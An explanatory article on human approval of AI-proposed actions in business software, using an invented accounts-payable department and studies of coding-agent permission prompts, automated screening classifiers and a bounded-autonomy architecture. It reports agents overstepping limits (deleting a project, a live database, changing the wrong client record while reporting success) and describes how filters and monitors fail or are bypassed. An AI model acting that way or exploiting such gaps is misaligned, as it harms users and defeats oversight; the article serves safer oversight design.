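# Human decision authority over AI-proposed actions in enterprise software

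## What it means for a person to decide when AI proposes

Human decision authority over AI-proposed actions means that an AI component in business software works out an action and a person decides whether it happens. The AI might draft a payment to a supplier, rank job applicants, recommend that an insurer refuse a claim or suggest a correction to a customer's record. Each is a proposal, which has no effect until something else carries it out. The person whose decision the software waits for is the approver, and the point where the action waits is the approval gate. The arrangement matters most for consequential actions, meaning those that move money, change an official record, affect someone's rights or are hard to undo.

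Small versions of this decision are already common. In the to-do-list application Todoist, an automation stops before a bulk deletion and asks the user to choose between deleting and cancelling, as Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* explains. Researchers studying cockpits, control rooms and air traffic control have worked on the idea since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their evidence comes from pilots and controllers, so it gives reasons to expect a problem in offices but doesn't measure how large the problem is.

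### Four steps from information to effect

An action in business software has four steps. Someone or something gathers the information, proposes an action, decides on it and executes it. For a supplier payment, gathering means reading the invoice and finding the matching purchase order and delivery note. Proposing means producing a specific payment, with an amount, a bank account and a date. Deciding means choosing whether to send that payment. Executing means instructing the bank and recording the payment in the ledger. The ledger is the company's system of record, the database it treats as the official version of its facts.

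AI can perform some of these steps without performing the others. For example, a tool that only reads invoices performs part of the first. This subject mostly concerns arrangements in which the AI gathers information and proposes an action, a person decides, and conventional software executes the decision. A person can also perform only the last step, as when a clerk enters whatever payments the AI has selected without deciding on any of them.

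The standard academic version of this division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was meant to provide an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its four functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so a system may be highly automated in analysis and barely automated in action. *Impacts of machine learning on work* applies the same four stages to office work that consists of processing information. The model fits approval software closely but not exactly, because its third function covers both narrowing the options and picking one. In approval software, the AI does the narrowing and a person does the picking. "Proposing" here therefore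 includes the analysis and the narrowing, and "deciding" means only the final choice.

### An invented accounts-payable department

The calculations throughout use one example, an accounts-payable department whose AI proposes 400 supplier payments a day. Of these, 2 percent are wrong, with errors such as a duplicate invoice or a fraudster's bank account in place of the supplier's. Two approvers and four clerks work 7.5-hour days. Reviewing a proposal takes 3 minutes, and preparing a payment by hand takes 9. Approvers stop 60 percent of the wrong proposals they review (their detection rate) and wrongly reject 5 percent of the right ones.

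In this invented example, if every proposal gets a full review, the approvers stop an average of 4.8 of the 8 wrong proposals a day and let 3.2 through. They also reject an average of 19.6 of the 392 right ones. The share of outgoing payments that are wrong falls from 2 percent to about 0.85 percent, but about four in five rejections are of correct payments.

### Levels of automation, and what silence means

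Thomas Sheridan, who wrote the 2000 model with two co-authors, had been ranking ways to divide work between person and machine since the 1970s. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces his ten-level scale. The table paraphrases the scale and applies each level to payments.

| Level | What the machine does | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk prepares the payment from the invoice |
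| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every open order the invoice might match |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three likely matches |
| 4 | Suggests one | The AI drafts a payment, and a clerk enters it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The payment goes out when the approver accepts it |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment goes out at 4 p.m. unless someone stops it |
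| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The approver gets a notice of each payment made |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The approver can look payments up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so determines | The software selects which payments to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Payments go out and nobody hears of them |

For decision authority, the important dividing line is between levels 5 and 6, because they differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the approver is ill or busy, a level 5 system holds a payment, but a level 6 system sends it.

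Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the automation cannot act until the pilot has explicitly agreed, from management by exception, in which it can start actions by itself and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. An early example of management by consent is the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. AI policy makes nearly the same distinction between a person "in the loop", who must act before the system can, and a person "on the loop", who watches a system that is already acting. Vendors' terms vary. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page for users of AI agents, uses "human-in-the-loop" only for approval in advance and "supervised autonomy" for agents that act at once and leave a log for someone to check. It suggests deciding whether supervised autonomy is suitable by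 asking if catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough, which it probably would not be for a payment to a fraudster's account.

A system that a person can override is different from one that cannot act without a person's approval. An override is a human decision that differs from the AI's proposal, and both kinds of system may permit it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes the ability to override, which allows people to correct errors, from a requirement for human judgment, which prevents the action from occurring without sign-off. A company that advertises "full human override" may therefore be describing a system that pays 400 suppliers without anyone's approval.

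People who work with automation tend to prefer that it act only with their consent. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, reports a strong preference for consent, most often because the pilots wanted control. But their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless vetoed, when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. These conditions are also common in invoice processing. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with drone operators, compared several levels of autonomy, including modes in which the machine advised, asked for consent or acted subject to veto. Performance, stress and workload were all better with consent and veto than at the two lower levels. Advice saved little effort because participants still had to check each picture themselves. Stress rose slightly from consent to veto, and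 one participant complained of having no control and "just reviewing".

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to writers such as Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 recommended that managers see only summaries in which an assistant had already marked the unusual items. Computers later took over the assistant's job. To see how management by exception would work in air traffic control, Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of a proposed system and had them resolve simulated incidents together. Early in an incident, the controllers had too little evidence to justify taking back control, and by the time the evidence was clear, they had to take over while the situation was deteriorating. Automatic flags did not solve this problem, because someone had to set the threshold for them and they typically came too early or too late.

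Consent avoids that timing problem because the action waits for approval, but the person may still not notice what is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, the clearance or the automation's next action conflicted with what the pilots would want. The pilots were working at level 5, with a formal right of refusal, but they often missed the conflict and so failed to refuse the action, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

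That result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the scale. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such frameworks predict human performance well enough to guide designers. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, an essay published by the US National Academies, disputes the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, citing drivers who choose whether to use automatic parking. Both objections seem right insofar as a level number describes who may act and when, but not whether the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

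### Formal and effective authority

A person has formal authority over an AI-proposed action when the software permits their role to accept or reject it and logs the decision under their name. They have effective authority when they can change the outcome for a reason, which requires information, competence, time, the power to refuse and a workable alternative to accepting. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a person can remain nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options. Their paper is conceptual and concerns armed forces, but a company that buys its payment AI from a vendor can end up in the same position.

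An approver who sees only the AI's summary of an invoice can check little more than whether the summary is consistent with itself. To catch a changed bank account, she needs the supplier's earlier details on the screen, and she has to know what a normal payment to that supplier looks like. Olson and Sarter attributed their pilots' misses to a combination of the same two problems, poor feedback from the system and difficulty predicting what it would do next. *Human control of AI systems* cites two extreme cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447, in which the operators were formally in charge but could neither work out the cause of the failure nor see how to resolve it.

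The time an approver spends is easier to measure. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person looks over for three to five seconds and then labels as human. At four seconds each, one approver in the invented department would clear all 400 payments in under half an hour, compared with 20 hours at three minutes each.

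The power to refuse depends on the approver's manager as much as on the software. One condition in guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for EU institutions, is that operators can act independently without fear of repercussions, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (*Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, 2025). An approver whose bonus falls with every late payment does not meet that condition. A refusal must also take effect. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) say that when a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must implement the revised result.

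The workable alternative is the easiest of the five to overlook because it is not on the approval screen. Wei and Shu require that people be able to reject an output without breaking the workflow. In the invented department, a clerk may need 9 minutes to prepare a payment manually after a rejection. If the clerks are busy, or no longer know how to do it, the approver must choose between a doubtful payment and no payment, with a supplier on the phone. One way to check that the alternative exists is a removal test, which involves switching the AI off to see whether the work continues. Even when clerks are available, rejecting a payment takes more effort than approving it. According to the science news service idw, participants at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany debated how to avoid situations in which going along with an AI's suggestion is much easier than raising a well-founded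 objection.

Where these conditions fail, the AI has de facto autonomy, meaning more freedom in practice than the company's policy grants it, and reading the policy will not reveal this. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) says the effectiveness of oversight depends on how an organisation designs and carries it out, and asks for more robust oversight where the risk to people is higher. Commenting on the checklist, the law firm DLA Piper describes governance documents that keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time. Whether the law treats such a decision as human is a separate question.

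### The case for the arrangement and the case against it

The first argument for requiring a person's approval is that people can catch errors nobody anticipated. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) argued that designers of air traffic control cannot foresee every situation in such a complex environment, so human experience has to cover the rest. Bainbridge (1983) suggested that the operator's contribution may even become more crucial as control systems become more advanced. In the invented department, full review prevents nearly 5 wrong payments a day. The second argument is accountability. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls the NASA researcher Charles Billings reasoning that the human controller will ultimately be held responsible, and that nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. This supports requiring approval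 only if the approver has effective authority; otherwise it is a reason not to blame her. The third argument is legitimacy. Seck cites the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen for the claim that people accept an institution's decisions partly because of how it made them and under what authority. This claim is plausible for a refused insurance appeal but weaker for a stationery invoice, and Seck's benchmark of 11 cases does not test it.

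The first argument against full review is the cost of staff. Reviewing 400 proposals properly takes 20 hours a day, and the two approvers have 15 between them. Full review also delays payments, especially the 20 or so correct ones that approvers reject each day, which wait until someone establishes that nothing was wrong with them. False reassurance is probably a more serious problem because it is harder to see. Approvers still let through 3.2 wrong payments a day under full review, and would presumably let through more if they hurried or fell into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. The log shows a person's approval for each of these payments. A finance director who sees 400 human approvals there may then decide against other protections, such as calling the supplier whenever a bank account changes, that would have caught some of the errors the approvers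 missed.

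## Which proposed actions wait for a person, and how many a person can review

The invented department's two approvers together have 15 hours a day for reviews, but reviewing every proposal would take 20. Its software therefore has to sort proposals into those that take effect immediately without review, those that take effect but may be sampled for review later, and those that wait for approval.

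Most of the recent evidence on how people review proposed actions comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Their users answer approval prompts frequently, and the vendors record the answers. Judging a computer command is different from judging a supplier payment, so the percentages below don't apply to accounts payable, but the reasons behind them probably do.

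### Four criteria for sorting

Severity is how much harm a wrong action does, and reversibility is how much of that harm someone can undo. A company can usually recover a duplicate payment to a regular supplier as a credit on the next invoice, but it usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster's account. Legal effect means a change in someone's rights, as when an insurer refuses a claim. Uncertainty is the chance that a particular proposal is wrong, which is higher when the supplier is new or the invoice matches no order.

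Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, sorts actions by how much checking they need. The agent reads and searches files without asking, because those actions cannot change anything. It also edits files inside the current project, since developers can inspect and reverse the edits later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action. Many of the classifier's default rules concern severity and reversibility, such as those that block mass deletion of stored data or changes to shared systems. An accounts-payable equivalent would let the AI read invoices and redraft payments freely, but stop it before it instructed the bank or changed a supplier's account details.

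Whether an action waits for a person has to depend on what the action does, whatever its name. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the text of commands and ignored their effects. Such a filter may block the usual delete command but let the agent delete the same file with a short Python program. Accounts-payable software has the same weakness if it holds new payments for approval but lets the AI change the amount on an existing one.

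Deciding which actions should wait for a person is easier when a designer fixes the order of the steps and the AI only fills in some of them, because the designer then knows which step moves money. Most of the deployments observed in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) were of this kind. The paper describes a global bank's comparison of ten agent platforms and recommends using the least autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome.

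In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book, IBM architect Goujon (2026) envisions using both risk level and amount to set thresholds for involving a person, but leaves their calibration to future work. One way to set a threshold is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost when

p × L × d > c

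A review saves p × d × L on average, where p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, d is the chance that the approver stops a wrong proposal, and L is the loss that only a review beforehand would prevent. If one review costs c, the smallest loss worth reviewing is c / (p × d).

In the invented department, p is 0.02 and d is 0.6. Three minutes of an approver's time cost €4, at €80 an hour, so the threshold is 4 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about €333. If 250 of the 400 payments exceed it, reviewing them takes 12.5 of the 15 available hours. On average, those 250 include 5 wrong payments, of which the approvers stop 3. The other 150 include an average of 3 wrong payments, all of which go out. Reviewing those 150 as well would cost €600 a day and prevent less than €600 of losses.

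L is usually smaller than the invoice. If the company recovers 80 percent of the money it pays out by mistake, it loses only a fifth of each mistaken payment, and the €333 threshold corresponds to an invoice of about €1,667. L is occasionally larger than the invoice. For example, a €200 payment to a fraudster's account may establish that account in the supplier's record, so that larger payments are then sent there.

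The €4 excludes the cost of wrong rejections. Approvers reject 5 percent of correct payments, and if each of those rejections costs €6 in clerk time, c rises to about €4.29 and the threshold to about €358. The change is small, but it would be larger if suppliers charged for late payment.

The approvers can review at most 300 payments a day. If 350 exceeded the threshold, the company would have to hire someone or let 50 payments that were worth reviewing go through unreviewed. Only 250 exceed it, so the approvers have 2.5 hours left, enough to check 50 of the smaller payments at random. On average, one of the 50 is wrong. These checks measure the error rate among payments that nobody would otherwise look at, and they make it riskier for a fraudster to split a large invoice into pieces below the threshold.

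The formula works badly when the loss falls on someone other than the company using it. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so L in its own accounts is negative and no refusal would qualify for review. Either L has to include the claimant's loss, or an action's legal effect has to be enough by itself to make the action wait for review.

### When detection falls or the AI's confidence misleads

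The rule treats d as fixed, but if approvers hurry or tire, each additional review makes the others worse. Suppose the department reviewed all 400 payments in 15 hours, at 2.25 minutes each. If that pace reduced the detection rate from 60 percent to below 37.5 percent, the approvers would stop fewer wrong payments than when they reviewed 250. Even a smaller decline could make full review save less money, because the 150 extra payments put the least money at risk.

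At a detection rate of 5 percent, the threshold also rises to €4,000, so the rule oddly tells a company with inattentive approvers to show them fewer payments. That makes sense if nothing can improve their attention, but the company should first find out why d is so low.

The estimate of p can also be wrong. To focus review on doubtful payments, a company may use the AI's stated confidence to estimate p for each payment instead of applying its average error rate to all of them. Suppose the AI reports a 0.5 percent chance of error on a €1,000 payment to a recently changed bank account. The threshold at that p is about €1,333, so the payment goes out without review. If the true chance of error is 2 percent, a review would have saved €12 on average and cost €4.

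A more capable model may not solve this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that when two cases leave exactly the same record and only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. An invoice with new bank details can also look the same whether the supplier has switched banks or a fraudster has got into the supplier's email. When it does, the AI has no basis for being more confident about the genuine invoice than the fraudulent one, so somebody has to call the supplier.

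Vendors' demonstrations are a poor source for p too. At the bank that Ali and colleagues studied, a panel watched demonstrations and scored ten platforms on nine supposedly separate capabilities. The nine scores rose and fell together so closely that the panel was probably rating its overall impression of each platform. Random checks of a company's own payments are slower, but they measure the AI on the work it will do.

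### Seck's four tiers

Seck proposes software that considers the AI's confidence, how many of the specified sources returned data, and how many of the applicable rules the AI checked. The software also has the AI argue against its own conclusion, then assigns each decision to one of four tiers. AUTO decisions take effect without review. SPOT CHECK decisions also take effect, but 10 percent go to a person for checking. GATE and HOLD decisions wait for a person. The software can raise a decision above its default tier but never lower it.

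In April 2026 Seck reported a test of a system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. The system had to overturn each refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part or send it back for the insurer to redo. One appeal concerned surgery at two levels of the spine, only one of which met the insurer's criteria. The system correctly chose to overturn that refusal in part. It then failed its own challenge, switched to a wrong answer and failed the challenge again, after which the case went to GATE.

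Seck claims 10 correct answers out of 11, compared with 6 and 5 for two simpler, prompt-only methods. The paper's case-by-case results show 9, 5 and 4 correct answers, so each total seems to be one too high. The system still outperforms both simpler methods on the corrected totals. Both of its wrong answers were among the 7 cases it held for a person, and the 4 it released to SPOT CHECK were all correct. It put no cases in AUTO.

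Four correct releases are weak evidence, since a system that got half its releases wrong would still get four in a row right one time in 16. Seck chose the cases to expose the failures that the system was designed to prevent, and acknowledges that 11 cases in one field are too few to be confident in the accuracy figures. The simpler methods had no tiers, so all their errors were counted as taking effect unnoticed. Holding an error for a person doesn't guarantee that the person stops it. If reviewers caught 60 percent of errors, as the invented approvers do, and judged each case independently, they would catch both of the held errors 36 percent of the time.

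### Approval fatigue

The calculations so far assume that approvers pay attention to every request they receive. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many, mostly harmless, requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compare it to browser security warnings, which they say users click through more than 90 percent of the time.

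Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93 percent in the company's earlier account. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. In the invented department, approvers who fully reviewed every payment would still approve about 94 percent of them, because most payments are right. How often users avoid the prompts is better evidence of whether they review actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

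Anthropic also measured attention directly, using a form of seeded error, which is a wrong proposal deliberately placed in the queue. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, Anthropic changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

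The testers worked in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was testing a product meant to replace this kind of review. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between testers rather than a measure of the same people tiring. Even so, if developers protecting their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half.

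Users who are tired of prompts may also remove the approval gate, after which d is zero. Zhong and colleagues found that user review was a factor in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent was running with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fit both descriptions). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The reports come mostly from complaints on public forums, so they don't measure how often this happens. Some users also presumably chose automatic approval from the start, rather than because they were tired of prompts.

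Fatigue is likely to get worse if AI produces proposals faster than companies add reviewers. Li and colleagues cite a statement by Google that AI now generates 75 percent of its new code, with engineers approving it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed July 2025 survey responses from 860 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI. The developers mostly asked for help with checking, and wanted earlier quality checks to keep up with AI-generated code. They also wanted explicit limits on the AI's authority, even for tasks they thought it could plausibly handle. The survey covers one company and records what developers wanted, so it doesn't show how many hours review takes.

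### Ways to ask less often

Developers of coding agents have tried several ways to reduce the number of requests. Each has a rough equivalent in accounts payable.

| Remedy | What it saves | In accounts payable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Requests for anything inside a closed area | The AI may pay only listed suppliers, up to a daily limit | Flexibility, and protection for whatever is inside |
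| Plan-level approval | Requests for each step of a plan | The approver accepts a plan for Friday's payments | Review of details that emerge later |
| Session-wide permission | Repeated requests of the same kind | The approver clicks "always approve this supplier" | Review of later cases that only look the same |
| Automated screening | Requests for anything a second AI considers safe | Software holds unusual payments and releases the rest | A person's decision on everything released |
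| Staging | Interruptions during the work | The day's payments wait for one review of the whole batch | Speed, and possibly attention to single items |

A sandbox suits work that can stay inside it, but software development often can't. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked legitimate tests and builds, after which the tool offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off. A sandbox with badly set boundaries is also dangerous. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sandbox settings that let the agent write to live systems. Payments have to leave the company to be useful, so the nearest equivalent is a spending limit, which caps the loss but doesn't check whether any payment is appropriate.

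People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of those users may only have preferred a different plan, so the 39 percent does not measure how often people catch bad plans. Plans also leave out information. An approver who accepts "pay all invoices due on Friday" has not seen the bank details on an invoice that arrives on Thursday. Vague instructions cause similar problems in coding. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete versions of the code on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

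Users can grant session-wide permission with one click, and can easily grant too much. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which "don't ask again" would have covered every later use of an editing command, whatever file it changed. Such permissions accumulate, and Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to narrow them. In accounts payable, "always approve this supplier" would include payments to a fraudster who had changed the supplier's bank account. A permission limited to this supplier, this account and amounts within the usual range would still save most of the review time.

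Automated screening has spread quickly. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and reported that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked and that none had adopted screening that adapts to risk. By August, Anthropic was making such screening the default for several Claude Code plans. In Anthropic's tests, the screening classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission.

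The classifier stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, a much higher share than the testers did. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. A person who reviews what an automated screen lets through is therefore likely to catch a smaller share of errors than their usual detection rate suggests, because the errors that remain are often hard for both to detect.

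Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated screening. An AI model graded the harm. The two groups may have involved different users and tasks, so screening may not account for the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues object that someone who can manipulate the first AI may also be able to manipulate the second. The Anthropic design reduces this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's justifications or the web pages the agent has read. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

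Staging keeps the person's decision but postpones it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent work normally while holding its changes for one final review. Across 112 simple tasks, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it. The 0.4 figure excludes the final review, and a program answered the prompts, so the test does not show whether people would read the batch carefully. In 11 further tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid it in 8. In the other 3, the agent mistook the damage for normal behaviour, so catching it would have depended on the user. Two identical payments to the same supplier are easier to notice in a batch than in separate requests.

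### Approving each act or setting the rules

Most of these remedies ask the person to decide something more general than whether to approve a single action, and people disagree about how far to take this. Li and colleagues argue that setting and revising the standards a system works to requires human judgment, but that software can take over routine checks once someone has validated them. They would still require a check before any irreversible action.

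Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps a system can run between checks when each step builds on the last. If every step has at least a 95 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, then 13 steps have at least a 51 percent chance of all being right. A system can therefore run for 13 steps between checks if the target is 50 percent, but for only 2 if the target is 90 percent. The calculation suits an agent that sets up a new supplier step by step better than it suits 400 separate payments.

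The quality of the checks matters even more than their spacing. For an illustrative 100-step task, Li and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 3.8 percent that at least one check leaves an error in place, assuming that each check corrects 99 percent of the errors that reach it. If the checks correct only 60 percent, the rate at which the invented approvers stop wrong payments, the same formula gives an upper limit of 82 percent. A company that replaces frequent approvals with occasional checks therefore needs very good checks, which people clicking through prompts are unlikely to provide.

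Those who want a person to approve each action can reply that sampling finds a wrong payment only after it has gone out. If the hypothetical department checked 10 percent of its 150 small payments each day, the sample of 15 would include a wrong payment about once every three or four working days. That is enough for the department to notice over some months if the AI is getting worse, but it protects hardly any individual payments. A sample showing an acceptable overall error rate also does not help a job applicant whom the AI wrongly rejects.

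Sampling is also useless for very rare failures. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of whom works on driver-assistance systems and aims for a failure rate of one in 100 million per hour. No feasible sample of human checks could confirm that rate. From the interviews, they identified four ways in which organisations establish trust in AI-assisted software: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. Sampling seems closest to the statistical approach, and spending limits to containment. Bosch and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the amount of authority an organisation gives its AI should match its other safeguards, and that more autonomy is not better in itself.

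Much of the disagreement is about how well people could review actions if the software helped them. If approvers stop only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, approving each routine action takes a lot of effort and prevents little harm. But Anthropic measured people reading one command after another, and it is often hard to tell from a command what its consequences will be. Zhong and colleagues favour asking about the particular file that a command is about to touch, which is a question a person can answer. The Anthropic study did not compare automated screening with a well-designed approval gate, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. In an earlier account, Anthropic concedes that switching to screening is arguably a change for the worse for someone who already checks every action carefully.

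Rules can also fail, especially when they exist only as written instructions to the AI. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent did not follow the user's instructions, sometimes because the software had dropped them while shortening a long session. Wang and colleagues consider an AI's guess at what the user wants less reliable than rules that software can check exactly, such as a list of folders the agent may read. But formal rules are hard for ordinary users to write, and one system that used AI to generate them missed nearly 30 percent of the necessary ones.

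In accounts payable the two positions are compatible. People can set the €333 threshold and require a phone call to the supplier whenever a bank account changes, and approvers can still decide individually on the 250 payments above the threshold. The arrangement weakens if a manager can raise the threshold whenever the queue gets long, because each increase takes more payments out of human review. Changing the threshold is therefore itself a consequential action and should wait for approval by someone who is not responsible for clearing the queue.

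## How software stops the AI from carrying out its own proposals

A rule that payments above €333 wait for approval works only if the AI has no other way to pay. A company can write the rule into the AI's instructions, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents don't always follow their instructions. Giving the AI no means of paying is safer. The AI can then only submit a request in a fixed format to the accounts-payable application, which holds the connection to the bank and runs or rejects the request.

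Sohail and Haider (2026) describe an architecture of this kind in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*. They built it for an application that manages client records. Their software, the Bounded Autonomy Layer, sits between a language model and the application. They assume that the model will keep making mistakes and try to limit what those mistakes can affect.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a clerk in the invented department types "pay last week's Harlow invoice", and the invoice is for €2,400. The steps below are Sohail and Haider's, applied here to payments instead of client records.

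The process starts with a list of permitted actions. For each action, developers write a contract that specifies the input it needs, what makes that input valid, who may perform the action and which code carries it out. The model receives only the actions' names, descriptions and input fields. An administrator has to publish each new version of the list and can restore an earlier one. If the list contains no action for changing a supplier's bank account, the AI can't request that change, however the clerk phrases the instruction.

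The software then removes every action that this clerk may not perform. She can draft payments but not release them, so "release payment" disappears from the model's list. If a permission check crashes, the software leaves the action out. An early version of the layer calculated permissions once per session and missed later changes, such as a new role, so the current version recalculates them when the user's situation changes.

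To propose the payment, the model fills in a typed request, a form in which each field accepts only one kind of value. If the form has a field for a bank account number, the model may copy a fraudster's number into it from a forged invoice. A forged invoice can't redirect the money by itself if the form asks for a supplier number instead and the application looks up the account in the supplier's record.

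The application next validates the proposal against the same rules it uses for payments that clerks enter by hand, so it might reject an invoice that the ledger already shows as paid. A useful rejection names the faulty field. When a user in Sohail and Haider's trial asked for a new client record for "Acme", validation reported that the email address and phone number were missing. The model asked for them and finished after one round. With validation switched off, it received only a general failure message and needed three attempts with guessed values.

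Validation can't determine which supplier the clerk meant, because the department buys from both Harlow Print and Harlow Packaging and she may pay either. The application searches its supplier records for "Harlow", finds two matches and shows her both to choose from. An ordinary database search triggers this choice, so the model doesn't have to detect the ambiguity. But Sohail and Haider's contract for updating clients also accepts an identification number in place of a name. A wrong number would presumably match only one client, so the application wouldn't offer a choice.

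Because the payment exceeds €333, the application now holds it at the approval gate. Sohail and Haider's version of the gate shows the user the planned actions, and she can confirm them, remove some or cancel them all. Her approval applies to only one conversation, so a "yes" typed in another can't release the payment.

After approval, the application's own payment code instructs the bank and updates the ledger. The same code runs when a clerk uses the payment screen, and it checks authorisation again. The model never has the bank's key. Ensuring that the payment sent is exactly the one the approver saw is a separate problem.

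### The Bounded Autonomy trial

In April 2026, Sohail and Haider reported a comparison of the full system, the same system with its permission filter, validation and confirmation switched off, and manual work. The tests ran on a copy of the application that held no live data, and each of 25 tasks ran once in each of the two AI conditions. Most of the tasks were meant to provoke a particular failure. The table shows the number of tasks completed, calculated from the paper's percentages. A task counts as completed if it had the correct outcome, which for a forbidden action means that nothing happened.

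| Kind of task | Tasks | Full system | Three layers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the user may not perform | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Requests with missing details | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ambiguous names | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several actions in sequence | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Records in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Routine work | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Actions not yet on the published list | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 23 | 17 |

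The full system made no unsafe changes, and neither of its two incomplete tasks altered a record. With the layers off, the AI changed the wrong client's record twice. In one case, the user asked it to update John's phone number in a workspace with three Johns. The AI picked one and reported success. The application's own checks missed both errors because the user had permission, the workspace was right and the data were well formed. Those checks stopped all three forbidden actions on their own, so a well-built business application already prevents part of the harm.

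Sohail and Haider took the manual timings from published industry figures rather than measuring them, and assumed that all 25 tasks would succeed when done manually. They estimated that a routine action takes 81 seconds by hand, compared with about 6 seconds with the full system and about 4.5 with the layers off. The claimed 13.5-fold speedup therefore compares the full system with an estimate, and it covers only the routine tasks. Across all 25 tasks, a person had to step in 8 times when the full system was running.

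Surprisingly, the AI completed more tasks with the safety layers than without them. Five of the six extra tasks involved ambiguous names or several actions in sequence. With confirmation off, the model sent the actions in a sequence so quickly that every sequence failed. This may show only that a system designed around a confirmation step breaks without it. Software designed to run unattended would presumably wait for a new client record to exist before invoicing the client. Sohail and Haider acknowledge that they compared their system with a reduced version of itself, not with a different design.

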